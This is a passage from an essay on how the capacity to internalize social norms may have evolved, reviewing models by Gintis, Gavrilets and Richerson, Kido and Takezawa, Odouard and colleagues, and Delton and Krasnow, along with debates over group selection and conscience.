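Gintis then adds an altruistic norm, which multiplies the fitness of those who follow it by 1 − *s*. The norm persists when *s* is less than *γ*. Suppose everyone follows it except a few people who have dropped it. They have 1/(1 − *s*) times as many children as their neighbours, but a fraction *γ* of the children who would have taken after them adopt the norm from the community instead. Their number therefore changes by a factor of (1 − *γ*)/(1 − *s*) each generation.

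Suppose *γ* = 0.3. If the norm reduces fitness by *s* = 0.1, the factor is 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, so 100 people without the norm are followed by 78 in the next generation, and the norm persists. If it reduces fitness by *s* = 0.4, the factor is 0.7/0.6, or 1.17, so the 100 are followed by 117 and the norm declines.

For the capacity to internalize to spread, people who have it must also be fitter than people who lack it. With *t* = 0.5, *u* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.1, someone who internalizes both norms has a fitness of 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 1.22, compared with 1 for someone who cannot internalize. The harmful norm spreads with the useful one, as Simon's tax does with docility. If the harmful norm were heavily taught, with *γ* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.4, it would persist among internalizers, but their fitness would be only 0.81, too low for the capacity to spread. Gintis expects *s* to be small, which would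 avoid this. He made the same argument to economists a year later in *The genetic side of gene-culture coevolution* (2004).

Hitchhiking requires *γ*. In *The Puzzle of Prosociality*, Gintis (2001) proves for a simpler model without genes that the selfish norm always drives out the altruistic one when *γ* is 0. Altruistic parents have fewer children, so teaching at home cannot sustain the norm by itself. The model therefore gives no reason to expect norms that disadvantage their followers to last among agents, human or artificial, that no community socializes.

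### What *γ* includes

Gintis counts many things towards *γ*: rumour, shunning and ostracism; rituals such as dancing, prayer and the ceremonies of marriage, birth and death; and, in modern societies, schools and churches. The model cannot show which of these is responsible for a given *γ*, because its equations would be identical whether a band reached 0.3 through stories around the fire or through ostracism. But norms that reduce the fitness of those who follow them could last with little or no sanction if stories are enough, and not if ostracism is needed.

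In this model, even shunning is a kind of teaching. It changes what people value without depriving them of food, partners or children, so the model leaves out the losses that Boehm's account depends on. Other models add punishment explicitly. Gintis supports a high *γ* by pointing out that influences like shunning are found everywhere, not by measuring how many people they convert.

Someone also has to do the socializing that *γ* measures. Gintis admits in a footnote that socializing other people's children is usually a burden and benefits people outside the family, so it is a form of altruism that itself needs explaining. The burden may be small, at least for gossip and criticism. Among the Ju/'hoansi Wiessner studied, people who took part in group punishment seldom suffered bad consequences.

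### Why calculators do not simply mimic

Well-informed people who calculated their own advantage would do better than Gintis's internalizers. They could wash, plan ahead and work hard whenever it benefited them, without being altruistic or bearing the cost *u*. Gintis replies that people who cannot internalize norms can mimic those who do, but have no desire to.

Gintis argues that no animal aims at fitness as such. Animals pursue goals that served fitness in the past, and those goals continue to serve it well while the environment stays constant. Human culture changed living conditions faster than genes could follow, so people's inborn goals became poor guides to fitness. Internalization let each generation adopt more suitable goals. Someone without the capacity could see how others behaved but would have no wish to behave that way. Sociopaths, whom Gintis puts at 3 to 4 per cent of men,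 imitate empathy and helpfulness only while it suits them. Kido and Takezawa class his model with others in which following norms is part of what people want.

This explanation depends on change, not on *q* (the share of occasions on which breaking a norm is advantageous). It even poses a problem for the idea that constant sanction produced internalization. If disapproval had been a constant danger, selection could have favored a strong inborn fear of it. That fear would have made people careful around others but given them no reason to be honest when alone.

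The explanation also works better for prudence than for honesty. A man with no inborn interest in hygiene may gain from acquiring one, but a hungry man alone with a carcass already wants what would benefit him, and an honesty norm makes him worse off. Gintis can account for the honesty norm only through hitchhiking.

### Copying successful people

Critics objected that in models like this people accept norms regardless of their payoffs. Gintis agreed that this was unrealistic and added a step in which people who can internalize sometimes meet someone more successful and switch to that person's norms. The most successful people have the useful norm and lack the altruistic one, so copying makes altruism less common. The altruistic norm persists only when the strength of copying, *α* (alpha), is less than (*γ* − *s*)/(1 − *γ*). With *γ* = 0.3, a norm that lowers its holder's payoff by 0.1 survives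 copying up to a strength of 0.29, while one that lowers it by 0.25 survives only up to 0.07.

Gintis thinks copying is usually too weak to destroy altruistic norms unless following them takes a large personal sacrifice. In his 2001 model, when the sacrifice is intermediate, either the altruistic or the selfish norm can dominate, depending on where a society starts, and an outside shock can switch it from one to the other. When the sacrifice is larger, altruistic and selfish people coexist.

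André's *Is culture what makes us cooperate?* reviews less favourable results from Laurent Lehmann and colleagues, who modelled what happens when people imitate whoever is better off. They found altruism less likely to evolve through such imitation than through genetic inheritance, and aggression more likely. If everyone copies the most successful person in the group, someone who harms all his neighbours comes out ahead of them and gains imitators. In their models, culture helped altruism when people chose whom to copy for some other reason, such as prestige.

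### Harmful norms and competing groups

The condition that *s* be less than *γ* can hold even if the costly norm helps nobody. A norm that harms the whole group can hitchhike just as well, and Gintis gives costly displays of physical prowess as an example. He uses competition between groups to explain why most surviving norms are nevertheless beneficial.

He simulated 256 groups of 100 people, with a different costly norm in each group. The norm's effect on everyone's fitness could range from doubling it to reducing it to zero. In each round, typically 5 per cent of a group moved to a neighbouring one and dropped their altruistic norm on arrival. Copies of other groups replaced those that died out. Within 100 rounds the share of altruists rose from 10 per cent to more than 85 per cent, and no group with a harmful norm survived. The average *γ* rose from 0.30 to at least 0.45, while the average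 strength of copying, which helps the individual who does it but harms his group, fell from 0.25 to 0.09.

However, the starting conditions were favourable. Gintis drew *γ* from the range 0 to 0.6 but *s* from 0.01 to 0.10, so *γ* would have exceeded *s* in about nine groups out of ten if all values were equally likely. In every group, 26 of the 100 members could already internalize. The simulation is good evidence that competition can sort helpful norms from harmful ones once the capacity is fairly common, but it does not show how the capacity became common.

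### Do people learn costly conduct blindly?

André, an evolutionary biologist, has a more basic objection. Altruistic acts by definition leave the actor worse off, and selection has very probably shaped people to avoid acts that they can see will do this. He argues that people would rely on general rules for learning from others only when they understand nothing about an act, which he thinks is rare. A girl may copy her mother's way of preparing a root without knowing what it is for, but she can see that giving away half her meat leaves her with less. André and Morin (2011), in *Questioning the cultural evolution of altruism*, argue that culture produces true altruism only through maladaptive learning. In their view, such theories therefore have to explain why people learn maladaptively instead of why they act altruistically.

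Simon and Gintis both answer that people cannot easily tell the two kinds of norm apart, because moral and practical beliefs are mixed together. Many people have believed, for instance, that immoral acts cause disease, just as poor hygiene does. Gintis adds that altruistic norms share no inherent feature that a gene could act on. If a mutation made people immune to one such norm, others would replace it. A general ability to tell the two kinds apart would be complex, and each small step towards it would have to be beneficial on its own.

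This explanation works well for norms that require small or hard-to-see sacrifices. Telling the truth usually benefits the teller, so a child who learns to value it may not notice the exceptions. But it does not explain obvious sacrifices well. Gneezy's advisers knew exactly how much they would gain by lying, and nearly half told the truth even when the gain was $10. *Theories of the evolution of cooperative behaviour*, a survey of the field, concludes that people knowingly make sacrifices for others, rather than cooperating by mistake as most theories imply. This conclusion is a problem for Simon's account to the extent that his altruists don't notice what they are giving up.

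This is less of a problem for Gintis. Someone who has come to value honesty can know that it will leave her worse off and still be willing to be honest. She had to be uncritical only when she learned the norm, probably as a child.

Selection might still have produced children who were more selective about which norms they absorbed. Henrich (2003), in *Cultural group selection, coevolutionary processes and large-scale cooperation*, argues that every evolutionary explanation of altruism depends on some constraint that keeps out mutants who would exploit the altruists. His simplest example is an imaginary gene that gives people green beards and makes them help others with green beards. It spreads until a mutant appears that has the beard but does not help. In Gintis's model, the equivalent mutant would absorb the useful norm and reject the costly one. With the numbers used above, its fitness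 would be 1.35, about 11 per cent higher than that of someone who accepts both.

At *s* = 0.01 the advantage would be only 1 per cent, and a choosy child could easily lose that much by rejecting a few useful lessons along with those that lower fitness. Hitchhiking is therefore a convincing explanation of norms that lower fitness only slightly. It is much less convincing for norms that require people to give away most of a kill or risk their lives in a fight, unless other people also make those who reject such norms worse off.

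## Does punishment by group members favour internalization?

Punishment makes people who reject a burdensome norm worse off, so it could protect norms too burdensome to spread by hitchhiking. But punishment alone favours obedience whatever the motive, so people who calculate whether to obey can do well too. Several simulations test whether punishment can also favour people who value the norm itself.

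### Weighing payoff against principle

In *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, the biologist Sergey Gavrilets and the cultural evolution theorist Peter Richerson built the model that later ones draw on. Members of a group repeatedly decide whether to contribute to a joint effort and whether to punish free riders. The effort can be "us versus nature", such as hunting together or driving off predators, or "us versus them", in which groups compete over territory, mates or trade routes.

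Each agent chooses whatever gives it the most utility:

utility = (1 − *h*) × material payoff + *h* × normative value

The normative value of an act is how strongly the group's norm favours it. An agent that both contributes and punishes gets the sum of the two values. The weight *h* is inherited and lies between 0 and 1. An agent with *h* = 0 cares only about its payoff, and one with *h* = 1 follows the norm regardless of its payoff. Agents start out indifferent to norms, so any internalization has to evolve.

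The weight rose under a wide range of conditions, in both kinds of joint effort. But it rose much more easily, and changed behaviour much more, when the norm promoted punishing free riders. Norms that promoted only contributing had little effect. According to Odouard and colleagues, part of the reason is that internalizers contribute without being forced, so their group does not have to punish them.

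Intermediate weights were the most common. Some populations had a few "oversocialized" agents, who would make extreme sacrifices for the group, and a few "undersocialized" agents, who were immune to norms. NIMBioS, the mathematical biology institute where Gavrilets worked, compared the oversocialized agents to suicide bombers and the undersocialized ones to psychopaths. The comparison with bombers is speculative, because devotion in the model is only inherited, and no organization recruits or trains people.

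### Why norms of punishing work better

Kido and Takezawa repeated the "us versus nature" version with a much finer range of norms. They gave contributing and punishing each a value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and ran each of the 121 combinations 25 times. There were 500 groups of 16 agents, and each agent lived for 40 rounds. In each round, an agent had a one-in-four chance of changing its behaviour to whatever would have served it best given what the others had just done.

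Where cooperation evolved, more than 80 per cent of agents contributed, 30 to 50 per cent punished, and the average weight settled between about 0.2 and 0.4. Cooperation evolved when the norm's value for punishing was high and its value for contributing was lower. It also evolved reliably when both values were 0.5. But when the value for contributing was raised to 1.0 and the value for punishing stayed at 0.5, only about 3 per cent of agents contributed.

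The payoffs help explain this. Contributing lowers an agent's payoff by 1, however many others contribute. Punishing lowers it by 1 if everyone else is a free rider and by proportionally less if fewer are. The table shows how large *h* has to be before an agent will do each on principle. It leaves out a small loss from monitoring and whatever share of the extra benefit returns to the contributor.

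| Value of contributing, value of punishing | Contributes | Punishes when all others free ride | Punishes when a tenth of others free ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | above 0.67 | above 0.67 | above 0.17 |
| 1.0, 0.5 | above 0.50 | above 0.67 | above 0.17 |

Once punishment has made free riders rare, punishing the few that remain requires little sacrifice, so an agent with a fairly weak attachment to the norm will do it. Contributing on principle always takes a strong attachment. This is probably why norms of punishing are so much more effective than norms of contributing.

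The table also suggests why praising contributions can backfire. Suppose nearly everyone is a free rider. Under the first norm, any agent principled enough to contribute is also principled enough to punish. Under the second, agents with weights between 0.50 and 0.67 contribute but don't punish. They lose 1 each round and deter nobody, so the free riders around them have more offspring than they do. Kido and Takezawa likewise conclude that defectors easily invade a group of "nice guys" who are willing to cooperate.

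In these simulations the norm comes from outside, never changes, and prescribes only conduct that helps the group. Real punishment can also enforce norms that harm the group. Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, changed the public goods game so that each contribution harmed both the contributor and the group. Players contributed more when they could punish one another, and so ended up poorer. In a second experiment, most participants considered not contributing socially inappropriate, even though it was better for everyone.

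### Enforcers and compliers

An average weight of 0.3 can come from a mix of high and low weights. In the run that Kido and Takezawa examined most closely, the population had split into two groups. Some agents had high weights and punished free riders even when this lowered their own payoff. The others had low weights and contributed only because punishment by the first group made free riding a bad choice. This differs somewhat from Gavrilets and Richerson's finding that intermediate weights were typical, so the split may depend on the details of the model.

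Such a split could persist. A free rider loses 3 if everyone else in the group punishes, and proportionally less if fewer do. A self-interested agent gives up 1 by contributing, so it will contribute once more than a third of the others are punishers. In a group of 16, six enforcers are enough to make the other ten contribute. A seventh would not change the compliers' behaviour but would still have to monitor people and punish the occasional free rider, so selection within the group favours agents who leave enforcement to others. If too many do so, contributions collapse and the group does worse against its rivals.

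*Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, a review of the field, describes this as the second-order free-rider problem, in which everyone is better off if someone punishes free riders, but those who leave the punishing to others do best. One of Kido and Takezawa's runs shows the effect, with most agents both contributing and punishing for about 10,000 generations. Then weak selection against internalization set in, and the number of punishers fell by about half.

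In groups of eight, the weight evolved to very high values and almost everyone both contributed and punished. In groups of 24, cooperation evolved under fewer norms. This is weaker support than it seems for the idea that life in small groups favoured internalization, because in the model a punisher loses half as much payoff in a group of eight as in a group of 16. Small groups also differ more from one another by chance, which strengthens selection between groups. The median camp of warm-climate foragers has about 26 people, including children and the elderly, so 16 decision-makers is a reasonable guess.

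### Conformity as a starting point

Kido and Takezawa gave agents a second inherited weight, for conformity to the descriptive norm, which was whatever most of their group did in the previous round. When this weight started near zero, it stayed there, because copying the majority has no particular advantage in a public goods game.

But people may have been conformists already. Copying the majority is a good way to learn in a changing environment, and many animals do it. Evolution often puts an old trait to a new use (exaptation), as when feathers that had kept animals warm later helped them fly. When the simulation started with an average conformity weight of 0.30, cooperation evolved under many more norms. When the norm gave contributing a value of 1.0 and punishing a value of 0.5, the share of contributors rose from about 3 per cent to more than 70 per cent. Even when the norm gave no value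 to either, about 60 per cent contributed.

These populations ended up in one of two states:

| | Contribute | Punish | Average conformity weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation through punishment | 86% | 48% | 0.14 |
| Cooperation through conformity | 39% | 10% | 0.43 |

Many runs passed through the second state before reaching the first. In one of them, conformity produced cooperative groups within 300 generations. Cooperation then fell to about half, and by generation 2,500 enforcers had taken over and conformity had almost disappeared.

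Conformity is a weaker support for cooperation because it depends on how others happen to behave. In the simulations, groups that had become highly cooperative played another 40 rounds with the same members. Groups with enforcers became cooperative again, but groups of conformists often did not. Conformity also failed to help when children began life with their parents' conduct, probably because groups of free riders then passed on free riding too faithfully to change. Conformity may have helped enforcement get started, but in these simulations it rarely lasted as the main basis of cooperation.

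### When half of all acts go unseen

As Odouard and colleagues point out, Gavrilets and Richerson's agents can punish every free rider. None of them can cheat in secret, so the model cannot test whether people would resist doing so. In Odouard and colleagues' own simulations, about half of all acts go unobserved. Each agent has a different chance of being seen in each round, anywhere from 0 to 1, and knows that chance. Group members then share out what the contributors have produced and, at no loss to themselves, give nothing to anyone they saw free riding.

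A calculator contributes only if its chance of being seen, multiplied by the share it could lose, is at least the cost of contributing. If contributing costs 1 and a share is worth 2.5, the calculator contributes when its chance of being seen is at least 40 per cent, which happens on 60 per cent of occasions. If a share is worth only 1.25, it contributes on 20 per cent of occasions.

Internalizers gradually become willing to contribute even when nobody can see them, as long as most of the group contributes. If most of the group doesn't, they shift back towards calculating whether to contribute.

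The simulations started with 2 per cent of agents as internalizers. For comparison, the team also ran them with 2 per cent unconditional cooperators instead. It built two versions of the model to check that the results did not depend on its details. In one, 60 groups of 35 agents sometimes fought each other, and in the other, groups spread across a map and competed for foraging grounds.

The internalizers remained a minority, averaging between almost none and a third of the population depending on the settings. At intermediate ratios of benefit to cost, they still raised cooperation substantially, and in most of those cases they at least doubled the amount above what random error alone would produce. Most of the increase came from other agents. The effect was greatest when internalizers made up about 10 per cent of the population. In one version they reached a third, but they did little to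 raise cooperation because they had mostly adopted the local habit of not contributing.

Odouard and colleagues found three ways so few agents could have such a large effect. They call the first polarization. Because internalizers follow the majority, groups with many of them tend towards very high or very low cooperation. These groups are no more cooperative on average, but they differ more from one another, so competition between groups has a stronger effect and the most cooperative groups spread.

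Internalizers also help cooperation recover when it has almost disappeared. In a population of free riders, internalizers behave like everyone else, so they have no disadvantage and their numbers can grow by chance. Eventually one group has enough contributors for its internalizers to start cooperating, and it begins to outcompete its neighbours. In the version with a map, slumps of more than 3,000 rounds made up 33 per cent of the time spent at low cooperation when there were no internalizers, and 3 per cent when there were. This effect was much weaker in the other version, perhaps because its groups mixed too evenly for a cooperative cluster to form.

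Finally, internalizers stabilize cooperation once it is high. Their contributions increase everyone's share, so calculators have more to lose if someone sees them free riding, and they contribute more often as a result. In the version with fighting groups, mostly cooperative groups remained so from one measurement to the next 96 per cent of the time if more than 20 per cent of their members were internalizers, compared with 76 per cent of the time if fewer were.

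But in a cooperative group, calculators have more offspring than internalizers, because internalizers contribute even when nobody is watching and calculators do not. This disadvantage is greatest in the groups where internalizers contribute most when unobserved. As internalizers decline, cooperation weakens, and their numbers can then recover.

### How much internalization this explains

In the simulations, punishment produces many agents who obey the norm because they expect to benefit, and a smaller number who value it. This result is more limited than the simple evolutionary story, in which people punished norm-breakers so consistently that selection gave everyone a conscience. A contribution rate of 80 or 90 per cent in such a population would greatly overstate how many agents had internalized the norm.

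The enforcers in Kido and Takezawa's model have mainly internalized a duty to punish. It is not obvious that someone with that disposition would also return a wallet found on an empty street. The field evidence also gives little reason to think that such enforcers were common, since lone bystanders rarely punish on principle. Punishment in Odouard and colleagues' model consists of refusing to share, which is closer to what anthropologists report, but internalizers remain a minority in that model.

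In two other models, internalization can evolve without punishment. *Internalizing cooperative norms in group-structured populations* treats guilt as the inner motive for following a norm and examines how it can evolve with and without outside enforcement. *Cultural tightness and social cohesion under evolving norms* (Zimmaro, Grilli and colleagues, 2025) also leaves out competition between groups. Its agents play a game in which two people share a driveway blocked by snow. Clearing it costs 1, which they split if both shovel, and each gains 1.5 if it is cleared. Agents also get satisfaction from acting on the beliefs they express and from agreeing with others, and the weight they give to this satisfaction can change. They imitate agents with higher total utility, which includes money and satisfaction.

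With these payoffs, the population can split into two groups. About 65 per cent care almost entirely about norms and nearly always shovel, and about 34 per cent care almost entirely about payoff and almost never do. At these proportions, the two groups do about equally well. A norm-follower who acts on her beliefs gets the maximum satisfaction of 1. A payoff-seeker gains 1.5 whenever he meets someone who shovels, so he also averages 1 if two-thirds of people shovel.

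But this balance depends on counting satisfaction as success. In material terms, norm-followers average only about 0.83, while payoff-seekers average 1. People may well imitate neighbours who seem content, so the model plausibly explains how norm-following spreads through a culture. It does not explain how genes for internalizing could spread, because those depend on survival and offspring, to which contentment contributes only indirectly.

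### The dispute over group selection

The models with punishment all rely on competition between groups. In Kido and Takezawa's simulation, the weight on norms rises only because groups multiply every generation, on average, in proportion to how often their members contribute. This is an extremely strong form of group selection, and it doesn't take into account what members lose by punishing. In one version of their model, Odouard and colleagues assumed much less frequent fighting, about one conflict in four lifetimes. They also discuss an earlier model by Lehmann and Feldman, in which groups broke up and mixed completely every generation and conformity generally failed to promote cooperation.

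The payoff that punishers give up matters when richer groups win. *Exploring the Evolution of Altruistic Punishment with a PDE Model* (Cooney, 2024) follows up a simulation by Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson, in which punishment and group competition together sustained cooperation that neither could sustain alone. Cooney replaced the simulated individuals with equations for a very large number of large groups. His results are broadly similar when groups win because they have more punishers. When groups win because their members are better off, harsher punishment sometimes reduces the population's average payoff before it starts to increase it.

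Pinker (2012), in *The False Allure of Group Selection*, argues that group selection has no useful role in psychology or social science, though it is tempting because humans live in groups and some groups last longer than others. He also complains that people use the term for too many different things. In a reply, Henrich defends group selection models as a way of dividing the total effect of natural selection into parts. He compares them to the models animal breeders use, which track traits without tracking individual genes and still predict very well.

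Henrich's reply convincingly defends the method. Each simulation specifies exactly who reproduces and how often, so it does not depend on a vague idea of the good of the group. But a valid way of dividing selection into within-group and between-group parts cannot show that the between-group part was large in human prehistory, and the relevant disagreement is about its size.

*Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation*, by Richerson, Baldini and colleagues, is the main defence on that question. In a follow-up, Richerson and colleagues put the argument in the form Darwin used for natural selection: if groups differ, if the differences are passed on, and if they affect how well groups do, then selection among groups follows. They add that cultural differences between human groups are massive, while other species have modest ones or none. This is a good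 argument for selection among norms, but it supports the evolution of internalization less directly, because in these simulations the weight individuals give to norms is genetic, and migration keeps genetic differences between groups small.

Kido and Takezawa's results suggest a possible answer. In their model, half of each group's members moved to other groups in every generation, and genetic differences between groups remained small. But while cooperation was spreading, groups differed greatly in how much their members contributed, because a few extra enforcers can shift a whole group from free riding to cooperation. Small genetic differences could therefore have had large effects on how groups fared. When the researchers raised the migration rate to three-quarters, cooperation evolved under fewer norms. It is much less certain that real groups replaced one another often enough for this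 to matter.

Other critics doubt that there is anything for group selection to explain. Tooby and Cosmides (2016) argue that once we allow for intelligence, language and culture in human social networks, it is hard to find any cooperation that looks anomalous. In their view, supporters of group selection see anomalies because their models of reciprocity are too crude. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, accept that free riding needs a solution, since organisms by default save effort that gains them nothing. But they look for a solution that does not involve selection between groups. These arguments are strongest for cooperation among people who know each other, and they do not yet explain why someone would be honest when nobody could find out.

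Experiments on group competition provide limited evidence here. In *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, Rebers and Koopmans (2012) found that players punished free riders more, but not cooperators, when their group was competing with another. This fits the idea that group competition shaped human punishment. But the whole increase came from players making their punishment more conditional, which looks more like a response to circumstances than an internalized duty. The experiment also shows only how people react to competition now, and they could have learned that reaction from sport or politics.

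Researchers also disagree about where rules come from. In *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules*, Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017) propose that a group's rules largely reflect the interests of the members best able to enforce their preferences. If so, many of the norms people internalized would have served powerful members rather than the group, and competition between groups would have done less to favour the capacity to internalize norms.

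## Why not simply obey when discovery is likely?

Most agents in the punishment simulations obeyed because they could expect a better outcome that way. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, asked why natural selection had produced anything beyond this kind of calculation. He suspected that by the time humans evolved a sense of honour or guilt, they were already clever enough to foresee and fear punishment by the group. Even sociopaths understand the risk of being caught and try to avoid it. An additional feeling that restrains people when they expect to get away with something would seem only to make them miss good opportunities.

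Yudkowsky's tentative answer was that people underestimate their chances of being caught. They cannot foresee every way an act might be discovered, and sometimes they fail to notice a witness. An ancestor who stole whenever it looked safe could have been right nearly every time and still have lost overall, because being caught once could permanently ruin his standing or get him killed.

Suppose a thief gains 1 unit from a theft and loses 30 if he is discovered. If he thinks the chance of discovery is 2 per cent, he expects to gain 0.4 on average, so he steals. If the true chance is 5 per cent, he loses 0.5 on average, and a man whose conscience stops him from stealing does better. But a thief who judged the chance correctly would not have stolen either. And if the true chance is 2 per cent, the man with the conscience forgoes an average gain of 0.4 each time. In this example, conscience has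 an advantage only if people underestimate the risk often enough that the losses it prevents outweigh the gains it makes them forgo.

Nobody knows whether ancestral humans made this mistake. Testing it among living foragers would require comparing their guesses about the chance of discovery with the true rate, and the studies of the Ju/'hoansi and the Mentawai left out undiscovered offences. Yudkowsky himself conceded that the assumption might be unnecessary. Evolution usually equips animals to respond to immediate rewards, not to forecast distant ones. Early humans may therefore have been too poor at forecasting punishment to be guided by it, and an instinct to obey could have made up for this. Sociopaths who prosper today may do so because they are better educated than their forerunners, or better able to move away and start again.

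The economist Robin Hanson objected that if people underestimated the risk of being caught, evolution could have raised their estimate, which seems much simpler than building a moral sense. Yudkowsky replied that mutations do not easily encode knowledge. People fear snakes, but they are not born believing that snakes are more dangerous than they look. If evolution has to work through feelings, a feeling that one must not steal may be easier to build than a feeling that one's own reasoning about witnesses is wrong. A correction to the risk estimate would also have to be quite specific, since a man who overestimated every danger would be useless in a fight with another tribe.

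This makes a scruple a plausible solution but doesn't rule out Hanson's, because a feeling can raise someone's estimate of a risk as well as stop them from acting. People who are afraid of flying, for example, often overestimate the danger.

### The cost of a wrong guess

Even a calculator with accurate beliefs can do badly by acting on whichever possibility is more likely. Delton and Krasnow (2014), in *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains one-shot cooperation*, imagine a traveller at an airport who refuses to share a cab with a stranger. The next day he goes to a job interview, and the stranger is the head of the department. The traveller was right to think he would probably never see the man again. But he would have given up very little by sharing the cab, and refusing may have lost him the job.

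The prisoner's dilemma used earlier, with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, shows how lopsided the two mistakes can be. Let the partner be a reciprocator, who cooperates until the other player defects. The totals for the first player are:

| | They never meet again | They meet for 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 2 | 20 |
| Defects | 3 | 3 |

A player loses 1 by cooperating with a partner they wrongly expect to meet again, and 17 by defecting against a partner they wrongly expect never to meet again. If *p* is the chance that the encounter will be repeated, cooperating is the better choice when 17*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* is above 1 in 18. If a repeated encounter lasts only two rounds, cooperation brings 4 instead of 20, so *p* has to be above 1 in 2. For *n* rounds, the threshold is *c*/((*n* − 1)(*b* − *c*)).

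Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, tested this by simulating selection among 500 agents. The agents met in pairs, some for a single round and others for a number of rounds that varied by chance. Before choosing, each agent saw a number that represented clues such as a shared accent or a meeting far from home. Pairs that would meet again tended to have higher numbers, but the ranges overlapped, so no agent could be certain. Each agent then either defected in every round or played tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying its partner's last move. Agents with higher payoffs tended to have more offspring, and each run lasted 10,000 generations.

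The team ran two sets of simulations. In one, agents judged as accurately as possible whether an encounter was more likely to be one-shot or repeated, and selection acted on their motives. At first, these agents almost never cooperated when they believed an encounter was one-shot. In the other set, agents always acted on their beliefs, and selection acted on how much evidence they needed to believe that an encounter was one-shot.

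When half of all pairs were one-shot and the clue was moderately clear, an agent that believed an encounter was one-shot had a 16 per cent chance of being wrong. When motives could evolve, agents came to cooperate in 87 per cent of these encounters if repeated relationships lasted 5 rounds on average, and in 96 per cent if they lasted 10. With a clearer clue, the chance of being wrong fell to 7 per cent, just above the threshold of 1 in 18 (5.6 per cent), and agents still cooperated 47 per cent of the time in the 10-round case.

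When agents' beliefs could evolve, the agents became very reluctant to conclude that they would not meet a partner again. They cooperated in about 60 per cent of the encounters that were actually one-shot and defected in only 1 per cent of the repeated ones.

Delton and colleagues repeated this across a wide range of benefits and relationship lengths, and varied the share of one-shot encounters from 10 to 90 per cent. They think even 10 per cent is probably about ten times too high for ancestral bands. Cooperation in one-shot encounters failed to evolve mainly where cooperation would not have been advantageous in repeated ones either. The result was weaker but still held when agents defected by accident once in 20 times and their partners never forgave a defection.

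The two sets of simulations closely match the two sides of the exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Agents with evolved beliefs have Hanson's correction, a bias in what they think will happen. Agents with evolved motives have something like Yudkowsky's extra feeling, because they cooperate even when they believe they will get nothing in return. Both evolved easily, so the simulations cannot show which one humans have. Delton and colleagues suspect that selection altered both.

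An agent that tracked the exact chance of meeting again would do better than one with a blanket motive, because it could cooperate when in doubt and defect when an encounter was clearly one-shot. With the moderately clear clue and relationships of 10 rounds, about a third of one-shot encounters are clear enough that defecting is the better choice. Agents with evolved beliefs came close to this policy. Agents with evolved motives could not, because they had a single setting for every encounter they believed to be one-shot, so they kept cooperating even when the clue left almost no doubt. They seem principled partly because the programmers gave them so few settings.

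### From strangers to secrets

Delton and colleagues expect the same reasoning to apply to someone deciding whether anyone is watching, though they did not simulate this. In the example of the theft worth 1 with a penalty of 30, a calculator who judges the odds correctly should refrain whenever the chance of discovery is above 1 in 30. Severe sanctions can therefore keep *q*, the share of occasions on which breaking a norm is worth the risk, very low even if most offences go undiscovered. This weakens the case that constant observation is needed, but it also means much of what looks like conscience could be prudence.

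The argument depends heavily on the size of the penalty. The Mentawai demand double repayment for theft, which on its own is far too small a penalty to stop someone who weighs only gains and penalties from stealing in private. The argument works best for offences that could end a long partnership or get someone killed.

Some experimental results fit the idea that people hedge against being found out. According to Delton and colleagues, economists often find that telling people a game is anonymous does not make them more selfish. Giving falls when the experiment's setup makes anonymity obvious, and rises when a stylized picture of eyes is in view. People who tell the experimenter they believe no one will know may still act on a suspicion that someone will. If so, one-shot games lead researchers to overestimate how many people have internalized a norm.

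### Partners who forgive

A mistaken defection loses 17 only if it ends the relationship. McNally and Tanner objected in 2011 that the simulations left out hesitant strategies, which defect at first but may cooperate later, and forgiving ones, which take a partner back.

Suppose an agent plays ten rounds against a tit-for-tat partner, defecting in the first and cooperating after that. It gains 3 in the first round, loses 1 when the partner retaliates, and gains 2 in each of the other eight rounds. Its total is 18, compared with 20 for cooperating from the start. Mistaking a repeated encounter for a one-shot one now lowers the agent's total by only 2, so cooperating at the start is better only if the chance of meeting again is above 1 in 3, however long the relationship lasts.

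Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to McNally and Tanner*, accepted that hesitant strategies might reduce the advantage of cooperating first, but they expected selection to push in the same direction, only less strongly. With these payoffs, whether it does depends on how the partner responds to defection. An agent with a 16 per cent chance of meeting its partner again should cooperate if one defection ends cooperation permanently, and defect if the partner soon forgives. Delton and colleagues also argued that hesitant strategies cannot describe humans, who are often generous to a stranger on the first move. But the model is supposed to explain that generosity, so it is not a good reason to leave out strategies that lack it.

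Zefferman (2014) argued more broadly that reciprocity under uncertainty does not explain one-shot cooperation and that the results instead show the benefits of a norm psychology. According to Delton and Krasnow, two of his four simulations reproduced their result, but one-shot cooperation did not evolve in the other two, which used a more complex mix of strategies, and he concluded that cultural selection was necessary.

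Delton and Krasnow answer that in those two simulations an agent does best to defect in the first round even if it knows the relationship will be long, so it loses nothing by mistaking a long relationship for a single meeting. Their own model also predicts defection in that case. They also say that they assumed reciprocity had already evolved and asked what uncertainty would add, rather than trying to explain how reciprocity began.

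This is a fair defence of the model, but it narrows the claim. A bias towards cooperating with strangers evolves if cooperating first is already the best way to begin a long relationship, which depends on how local partners behave. This would favour a norm psychology, because someone who can learn how people in a given place treat newcomers will do well whether or not cooperating first is best there, while an inborn bias suits only the places where it is.

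Reciprocity may also support cooperation less reliably than it does in these simulations, because their agents can only cooperate fully or not at all. *Super-additive cooperation*, a talk abstract from the University of Lausanne, reports that neither repeated interaction nor competition between groups reliably supports cooperation on its own when agents can choose how much to give.

### When thinking is expensive

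Delton and colleagues' agents get their clue without giving anything up. In 2016 Adam Bear and David Rand published a model in which finding out about one's situation takes time and attention that could go to something else. *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition* (Bear, Kagan and Rand, 2017) describes how it works. A fraction *p* of encounters have future consequences, such as repeated meetings, effects on reputation or sanctions, and the rest are one-shot. An agent can follow its intuition, which is the same in every encounter, or deliberate and learn which kind of encounter it is in. Deliberating lowers its payoff by an amount that varies at random between encounters, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and each agent inherits a limit on the loss it will accept.

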